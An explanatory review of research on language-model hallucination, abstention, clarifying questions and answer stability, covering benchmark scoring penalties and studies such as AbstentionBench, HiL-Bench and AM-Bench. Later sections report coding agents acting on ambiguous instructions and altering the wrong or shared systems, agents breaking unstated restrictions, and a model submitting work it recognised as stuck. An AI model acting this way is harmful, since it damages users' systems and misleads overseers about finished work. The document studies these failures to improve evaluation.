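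Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen enough because developers judge their methods by benchmarks on which a model scores lower by abstaining than by guessing.

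"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined the ten benchmarks in four influential leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and HLE. Nine gave no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and HLE. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair one with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

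Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their prominence. Prominent benchmarks suit the argument because developers have the most reason to improve their scores on them. HELM's wider collection includes tests that credit "I don't know", but they are not on its main leaderboard. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other well-known tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for that answer.

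Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that more hallucination tests would help much. A developer who trains a model to guess less may gain on one hallucination test but lose on nine benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong. They contrast this with a model that starts too many replies with "Certainly", a habit that one dedicated test can fix because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other benchmarks. They propose instead that evaluators add a penalty for wrong answers to the established benchmarks and state the threshold t in each question's instructions.

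For decades, some exams for people have penalized wrong answers or given credit for questions left blank. They include India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. Their instructions explain the scoring, so candidates can work out when a guess is worth making.

The *Nature* article tests whether the change would let models reduce hallucinations without lowering their scores. The researchers had four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. If a model judged its two answers inconsistent, it abstained. Under ordinary grading, this precaution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer watching accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. When the prompt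 stated the scoring rule, the precaution helped every model at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers replaced abstaining in that case with a step that picked the better of the two answers.

The derivation proves that guessing raises a model's expected score on these tests, but not that the tests are why models guess. A developer can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though that model was less accurate on SimpleQA than the one before it.

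### Stating the penalty in the prompt

If models guess only because they assume that wrong answers carry no penalty, telling them about a penalty should make them more careful. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (January 2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from HLE, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and the much easier GSM8K. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "ABSTAIN", and set a penalty for a wrong answer that ranged from 0.1 to 100. It also asked for a confidence figure.

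At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The models still answered nearly every question, even on HLE, where most of them were usually wrong. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then calculated how the models would have scored if a simple program had submitted their answers only when their stated confidence was above the threshold. They divided each score by one plus the penalty, so that the worst possible result was close to −1. On HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini improved from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost 0. So the models' stated confidence contained useful information that wasn't reflected in their decisions to answer. But even with the threshold applied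 perfectly, all ten models scored below the zero they would have got by always abstaining, because their stated confidence was too high.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) had found much the same in 11 models with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

The four models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, and stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. They were mostly larger than the models Wang and colleagues tested, and they answered different questions. Their prompt also stated the threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to infer it from the penalty. However, a small check with penalties in the prompt gave similar results. All four models still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

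A rise in abstention may also have little to do with the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the threshold wording from the *Nature* experiment on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold.

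The models jumped from 20% to 91% mostly because of the new wording, though an evaluator who saw only the jump might conclude that they were following the rule. Wording also mattered in a larger model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt used for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases to find one that worked better.

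These results are evidence against stating the scoring rule in the prompt as a quick fix, but weaker evidence against rescoring benchmarks. Penalizing wrong answers changes how models rank even if none of them responds to the prompt, which gives developers who care about rankings a reason to train for the new scoring.

### Training on the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward, so that a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost the amount of the penalty. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it could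 solve. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Without a penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut errors to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only one point, but an accuracy leaderboard would still rank this safer model below the original. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and its accuracy fell to about 63%. At every penalty above zero, these models also scored higher than one trained to state calibrated confidence with the method of Damani and colleagues.

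Each of these models suited one level of risk. On the logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues had suggested that a single model might do best at every threshold if the prompt stated the threshold. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with the penalty stated in the prompt, its behavior changed in the right direction, but only weakly.

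Moon had similar trouble with OLMo 3 7B, an open model. After training with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order. Even then, the model answered 93% of the questions when asked to keep its reply to a few words. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports two explanations from earlier work for such failures: training on many thresholds at once gives too noisy a signal, or one model lacks the capacity to learn them all.

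A penalty for wrong answers also doesn't give a model an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, makes this point about its own method. If a model is 95% confident in answers that have a 60% chance of being right, it can follow a rule to answer only when its confidence is above 75% and still lose points, on average, on each question.

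### Objections to the penalty

The right value of t depends on the job. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for an elevator could be deadly. Kalai and colleagues concede that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical for a general benchmark. They argue that a stated threshold is fair to every model even if the number is arbitrary, and that evaluators can use several. This addresses fairness but is less helpful to buyers. An insurer, for example, would want results at a threshold that reflects its own costs, and HELM's history suggests that leaderboards tend to reduce tables of results to one figure.

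Users also seldom state a threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. The *Nature* article acknowledges that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. It would make sense to run both kinds of test and check that any caution a model learns under a stated rule persists without one.

A model can also exploit the penalty by abstaining too much. Abstaining on every question earns 0, which would have beaten all four leading models in the *Nature* experiment at penalties of 3 and 9. If errors do that much harm, 0 is the correct score, but nobody would pay for a model that never answers. Publishing the share of questions answered alongside the score makes excessive abstention visible. Moon also suggests checking whether a model declines a question at one threshold but answers it at a stricter one. In the worst case, one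 model did this or otherwise changed its decisions inconsistently on 40% of the questions.

Graders can also be too generous with vague replies. In Moon's experiment, 12.7% of replies under the original wording openly declined to answer in their first sentence, and the grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions. A model might therefore avoid the penalty by being evasive.

The commercial objection is that users may not want abstentions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people whose ratings help train models often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Those ratings are a poor guide to what users would choose if they knew which answers were wrong. For some jobs, such as brainstorming, guesses are welcome and t should be 0. For others, an abstention is useful because another person or system can take over. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem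 first to their most cautious model and then, if it abstained, to less cautious ones. This reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, close to the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 attempts.

### A benchmark that subtracts errors

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a factual test that penalizes wrong answers. They made it for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and its questions cover six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and t is 0.5. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

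Scores have risen a lot since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and 79% accuracy. The two versions are not directly comparable, but the newer one is harder for most models because the company removed questions that had become too easy. Contamination probably explains little of the improvement, since the 86 models tested when v1.1 launched did about equally well on its public and private questions.

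Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong (79 minus 67) and abstains or gives a partial answer on about 9%. So when it doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. The same answers would score about 43 with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer and about −29 with a penalty of 9, although the model might abstain more if the prompt stated those penalties.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or abstentions. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that knows very little can still have a low rate if it declines the questions it can't answer. This measure is therefore as incomplete as accuracy, but it rewards abstaining instead of guessing.

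Since then, the company has given abstention some weight in its main ranking, roughly as Kalai and colleagues wanted. In version 5.0, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% of the total and the non-hallucination rate for 5%. The guesser with 70 right and 30 wrong would therefore get 7 points towards the index, while the abstainer with 60 right and none wrong would get 11. The other 85% comes from eight other tests, so whether guessing raises the total score depends mostly on how those tests grade wrong answers.

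## Abstaining when a question lacks needed information

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason not to guess. What it should do instead depends on why it can't answer.

| Problem | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact | When is this little-known researcher's birthday? | Abstain, or look it up |
| The question omits a fact | The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much do I give my dog? | Ask for the dog's weight, or answer conditionally: 50 mg if she weighs 10 kg |
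| The question has a false premise | What year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity? | Correct it: the 1921 prize cited his work on the photoelectric effect |
| No one knows the answer | What did Julius Caesar eat on his tenth birthday? | Say that no record exists |

"I don't know" is a reasonable answer to the questions about the birthday and Caesar, although a web search might find the birthday. It doesn't help the dog's owner, who could supply the weight in seconds, which a search wouldn't find. It also leaves the mistake about Einstein uncorrected.

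*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) treats a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, plus constraints that link them and a target to solve for. It calls the problem underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine the target. For example, "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" becomes y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1. Since x₀ is unknown, y can't be determined. An ambiguous question, such as how far Cambridge is from Boston, is different because each reading of it has an answer.

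### A problem with a number removed

Missing information is harder to notice when the remaining numbers in a question still allow a calculation. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives an example from school competition mathematics. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number.

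If the list runs from 1 to n, erasing one number leaves an average between n/2 and n/2 + 1. The average here is 35 7/17, so n must be 69 or 70. The remaining n − 1 numbers add up to a whole number, so n − 1 must be a multiple of 17, which leaves n = 69. The numbers from 1 to 69 add up to 2,415, and the 68 that remain add up to 68 × 35 7/17 = 2,408, so the erased number is 7.

If the words "starting with 1" are removed, the list could still be 1 to 69 without 7, but it could also be 10 to 61 without 40, 18 to 52 without 21, or 27 to 44 without 37. All four have the same average. A model with standard reinforcement training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its algebra was correct for a list of that length, so someone who checked only the algebra could miss the assumption.

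Shi and colleagues trained another copy of the model partly on unanswerable problems, and it replied "I don't know", as they wanted. But it explained that infinitely many lists would fit, when only four do. An abstention can get full credit despite faulty reasoning, just as a numerical answer can. The model could have given a better reply by stating that the number is 7, 21, 37 or 40 and asking where the list starts. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to explain what is missing when it abstains. Such explanations are harder to grade than a bare "I don't know". The model that scored them agreed with human reviewers 86% of the time.

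### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested abstention in *AbstentionBench* using 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. They chose 17 existing datasets and made the other three by deleting everything before the final question in problems from GSM8K, GPQA and the mathematics part of MMLU. The datasets cover the last three cases in the table above, matters of opinion, and questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training.

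A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. Abstentions included saying "I don't know," expressing uncertainty, and answering only part of the question. The judge was right on 88% of a sample that people had labeled. However, the official judging prompt, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces, included whether the model being tested should have abstained. That could have led the judge to count vague replies as abstentions when abstaining was the right response, which would raise the scores.

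The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on MediQ, a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics and science, which reasoning training usually targets. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. This is good evidence about these two models because each was compared with its own starting model. It is weak evidence about reasoning models in general,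 because it covers only two pairs from early 2025 and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. This suggests that part of the problem arises after models detect that information is missing. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little increase in needless abstentions.

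### Training on solvable problems

Shi and colleagues tested whether reinforcement training itself makes models less willing to abstain. They started with about 40,000 competition problems and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, make some of them unanswerable in one of five ways:

- deleting key information
- making key information vague
- adding impossible conditions
- asking about something the problem never mentions
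- deleting the question itself

Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 300 of o3-mini's changes and judged about 87% of them correct, though their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.519). The researchers used 246 human-checked problems for testing. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

They then trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the original problems using the usual right-or-wrong reward. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three also declined fewer questions after training.

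The suspected cause is that the training set contained only solvable problems, which gave the model no incentive to check whether a problem could be solved. If a number seemed to be missing, the model could earn a point by assuming one but not by answering "I don't know."

Kirichenko and colleagues found supporting evidence in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded the model based on automatic checks of its answers. An earlier stage, in which the model learned to imitate example responses, had already reduced abstention on questions with missing context. The researchers suggest the examples included too few such questions.

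Shi and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining them. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Test | Trained only on solvable problems | Trained with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Declined: unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined: unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Declined: altered competition problems | 2% | 90% |
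| Accuracy: GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy: MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy: AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% |

This is good evidence that the mix of training problems matters, at least for small models. The share of unanswerable problems needed varied. The smallest model barely improved when they made up 10% of its training problems, but at 30% it declined to answer about 90% of unanswerable questions.

The accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from needless refusals, so either could explain the losses on GSM8K and AMC. The 99% for factual questions is also hard to interpret. All the tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, so the model may have learned either to recognize factual questions that have no answer or to decline factual questions in general.

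Another explanation, which Rivin offers in *Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful*, is that the people whose ratings help train models prefer answers over clarifying questions. Both explanations could be true. Rivin also ran nearly 200 problems from a commercial research-mathematics benchmark through an automatic checker, which flagged more than half as poorly posed. The evidence is preliminary, and the essay promotes a checking tool that Rivin helped build. But any poorly posed problem in a benchmark rewards models for guessing without saying so.

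### Asking for what is missing

Each problem in QuestBench lacks one fact, and the model has to choose from a list the question that would supply it. Leading models of early 2025 chose correctly more than 80% of the time on grade-school mathematics, but less than 50% on logic puzzles and on planning how to stack blocks. They often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem, so identifying what a problem lacks is partly a separate ability from solving it.

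Agents carry out tasks over many steps, so they may not discover that information is missing until they have started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. Each task contained three to five gaps or contradictions, and the agent had a tool for asking a simulated person about them. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

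| Model | Database tasks: told everything | Database tasks: had to ask | Programming tasks: told everything | Programming tasks: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

The GPT models rarely asked questions. Claude sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. These failures seem fixable with training. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask relevant questions improved both its questions and its pass rate. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, every model scores higher on the database tasks than on the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know common programming practice well enough to guess confidently instead of asking.

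A model that scores high on HiL-Bench may still fail to notice some kinds of missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, but in only 12.5% when the instructions omitted the goal. When the instructions omitted a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but broke the unstated rule in every one of those runs.

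It is somewhat unfair to expect an agent to follow a rule it was never told about. Agents that asked questions also got no replies, so asking a sensible question could leave the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. Success would have risen by 24 percentage points for missing goals but only 3 for missing restrictions, because agents seldom asked about restrictions. With three of the four harnesses, agents asked questions in only about a tenth of the runs with incomplete instructions.

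Guessing can do more harm when an agent can change real systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with 2,208 instructions for 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code when several branches might fit the description. In runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time across five combinations of agent and model. Agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system.

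The researchers had turned off the prompts that ask a person to approve each action. Those prompts would catch some of these errors, but the protection may be limited, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of such prompts, according to company figures that Ji and colleagues cite.

### Why a test needs both error rates

A model that always abstains gets a perfect score on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions. Adding answerable questions exposes it. Suppose a test has 100 of each:

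| Model | Unanswerable questions it answers | Answerable questions it declines | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Very cautious | 5 | 60 | 135 |
| Selective | 20 | 10 | 170 |
| Always answers | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the test used only the unanswerable questions, the selective model would rank third, behind the one that always abstains and the very cautious one. The total number of correct decisions isn't enough either, because always abstaining and always answering both score 100. An evaluator needs the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers and the share of answerable questions that it declines. For the same reason, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses separate accuracy figures for the two groups. The model must also give correct answers when it does respond.

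Precision, the share of abstentions that are justified, depends on the mix of questions. The selective model's 80 justified abstentions and 10 needless ones give a precision of 89%. If an insurer's customers asked 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, the same error rates would give 80 justified abstentions and 90 needless ones, and precision would fall to 47%. AbstentionBench measured precision and found it generally high, but that doesn't guarantee that most abstentions will be justified in production.

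The same problem arises with clarifying questions. HiL-Bench scores an agent on both the share of its questions that are relevant and the share of information gaps they resolve. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, reports that methods with similar rates of asking can differ substantially in how well they judge when to ask.

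In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with another wrong answer in its place. Both versions let the model abstain. Three of the models are compared below. The shares of right and wrong answers when the correct option was present are approximate because they combine several published rates.

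| Model | Correct option present: right | Correct option present: wrong | Correct option present: abstained | Correct option removed: wrong | Correct option removed: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 26% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as an error when the correct option is present. But a model that doesn't know an obscure research finding has good reason to abstain. When Astra answered these questions, it was right about nine times in ten, compared with less than six in ten for Sol. Astra gave fewer right answers than Sol but far fewer wrong ones, which an insurer might well prefer.

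Astra was worse at detecting when no option was correct. After the researchers removed the correct option, its abstention rate rose by only 11 percentage points, and it chose a wrong answer 26% of the time. Abstention rates differed greatly across the eight models, but removing the correct option raised them by an average of only about 5 points. No specialist had checked the questions, so errors in them may have obscured the effect.

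### BullshitBench and the style of a reply

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, contains 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Three models grade each response green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it raises some doubts but still engages, and red if it treats the question as valid. Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, reports green rates of 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 78% for Qwen 3.5, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 13% for DeepSeek V3.2. Claude models took the top 11 places. For several other model families, turning on reasoning lowered the score.

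All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a program that always replied "That makes no sense" would get a perfect score. Davis (2022) raised a related concern about a prompt that told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to reject nonsensical questions. Davis suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones and would also reject strange but meaningful questions. BullshitBench can't test for this because it has no such questions.

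*BullshitBench v2*, a methodology critique, analyzes 8,000 responses and argues that the test confuses recognizing nonsense with a particular way of replying. One question used the invented legal term "Fiduciary Intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the response zero. About 6% of the responses graded red explicitly identified the problem, as this one did.

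The critique also links the poor results for reasoning to reply length. With reasoning turned on, Claude models wrote slightly shorter replies and scored slightly higher on average, while other models wrote longer replies and scored lower. This doesn't show that the judges penalized length, because a model that accepts a nonsensical question usually has more to write about it.

These objections are stronger against the label "detection rate" in Gostev's charts than against the ranking. On the test's scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's models averaged 1.352 and OpenAI's 0.769. Moving every red answer that contains an explicit warning to amber would change those averages to 1.364 and 0.782, leaving the gap almost the same. The critique also concedes that scoring what the user receives is defensible. If an answer includes a warning that a medical concept is invented but still provides a treatment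 plan based on it, the patient may follow the plan.

The right score for a reply that flags a problem and then answers anyway depends partly on what a good reply should do. AbstentionBench counts expressing uncertainty as abstaining, whereas BullshitBench can give zero to a reply that flags the problem but still answers. This choice can greatly change a model's score. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that adjusted five models' internal activity to make them abstain more. Qwen 3.5 then abstained in 88% of its responses by a broad definition, but 60% of all its responses both abstained and tried to answer the question. Its abstention rate was 28% when only responses that made no attempt to answer were counted.

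## Stability when the wording or the run changes

An evaluator needs only one answer to each question to judge calibration, but at least two answers to the same problem, with the same or different wording, to judge stability. Suppose a customer asks an insurer how much it will pay for a $900 repair with a $200 deductible (the part the customer pays).

| Change | Example | A stable model | What a failure suggests |
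|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | "With a $200 deductible, what do I get back on a $900 repair?" | Still answers $700 | The model depends on familiar phrasing |
| Irrelevant text | The customer also describes the weather that day | Still answers $700 | The model can't tell which details matter, or the extra text upsets its calculation |
| New numbers | The repair costs $1,340 | Answers $1,140 | The model learned particular answers instead of a method, or its arithmetic is weak |
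| None | The customer asks the same question again | Still answers $700 | The model has a real chance of giving more than one answer |

One failure after a rewording is rarely enough to tell whether the new wording or chance caused it. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely ones. A model that gets the original question right 70% of the time will fail about 30% of the time even if the rewording has no effect, so an evaluator needs repeated runs of the original before blaming the new wording. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model pick the most likely token every time. This removes most of the variation between runs, but a model whose most likely answer is wrong will then keep giving that answer.

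### Flips that cancel out

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. The evaluator then adds irrelevant text to each question, and 50 right answers turn wrong while 50 wrong answers turn right. Accuracy stays at 80% because the gains and losses cancel out, but the flip rate, which counts changes in both directions, is 10%. HELM's robustness measure avoided this problem by taking the worst result across the versions of each question, so gains on some questions could not offset losses on others.

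Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for this pattern in eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, HLE and SimpleQA Verified. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question, built from random letters so that they could not contain a hint. Each model answered every question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten versions.

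With 20 answers on each side, they could estimate the change in the model's chance of being right on question i, written Δᵢ. Their measure of instability is the average size of that change, whichever way it goes:

Instability = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

If 5% of questions go from always right to always wrong and another 5% go the other way, instability is 10%. It is also 10% if accuracy shifts by 50 percentage points on each of a fifth of the questions, so the measure doesn't simply count flipped answers. Zhang and colleagues also reported the average drop among the tenth of questions whose accuracy fell most.

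| Model and test | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

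GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of a steady benchmark score hiding changes on individual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed by less than a tenth of a point, yet its chance of being right fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Gemini had the highest instability in the study, 13.6, but it is a weaker example of a hidden effect because its accuracy visibly rose.

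Some apparent instability would appear even if the gibberish had no effect, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate and picking the worst tenth selects for bad luck. The researchers simulated this by drawing both sides of the comparison from the answers without added text, then subtracted the simulated drop from the raw one. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the raw drop in the worst tenth was 36.8 points and the simulated drop was 10.6, which leaves 26.2. As a check, they chose the worst tenth using half of the answers and measured the drop on the other half. It was 29.0 points, so luck does not explain the effect.

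The affected questions differ from model to model. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers to MMLU-Pro into random halves, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average, while the average correlation between models was 0.00. A company therefore can't use one model's list of fragile questions to vet another model. Ambiguous wording did not predict which questions would be affected. Questions on which GPT-5.4 was already inconsistent tended to be affected more, but the correlation was modest (0.21), and the inconsistency did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse.

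Gibberish, random web pages, and earlier, unrelated questions and answers all made GPT-5.4 unstable when added to the prompt. Even ten tokens of gibberish had some effect. Web pages and earlier exchanges are more realistic additions than gibberish because an insurer's chatbot normally has such material in its prompt.

The figures in the table come from models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so they probably overstate the problem for people who leave it on. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut the drop in its worst tenth on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. A little reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 a lot, but raising the effort from medium to high did not shrink the drop in the worst tenth any further for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

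### Succeeding in every run

Let pᵢ be a model's chance of solving task i in one run. Accuracy is the average of the pᵢ. If the runs are independent, the chance of solving the task in all k runs is pᵢᵏ, and the average over the benchmark is:

Success in all k runs = (1/N) × Σᵢ pᵢᵏ

The three invented models below all have 90% accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Solves a task in all 8 runs | Solves it in at least 1 of 8 |
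|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% | Nearly 100% |
| Certain on half the tasks, 80% chance on the rest | 90% | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| Always solves 90% of the tasks, never the others | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A model with 90% accuracy must score between 43% and 90% on the eight-run measure, but accuracy alone doesn't determine where in that range it falls. The upper limit holds because the chance of answering a question correctly in all eight runs, pᵢ⁸, is never larger than the chance of answering it correctly in one run, pᵢ. The lower limit holds because the average of the eighth powers is at least the eighth power of the average, and 0.9⁸ is about 0.43.

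Which model a buyer should prefer depends on how the buyer will use the answers. If a model always fails the same tasks, taking a majority vote over repeated runs doesn't help, but a company can find those tasks in testing and give that kind of work to its staff. If a model fails every task one time in ten, testing can't show which tasks to give to staff, but taking the majority of three runs raises the chance of a right answer from 90% to 97% (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972).

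The choice of measure can also make a model look more reliable than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would pass 87.5% of the time under HiL-Bench's rule of one success in three attempts, but only 12.5% of the time if it had to succeed in all three.

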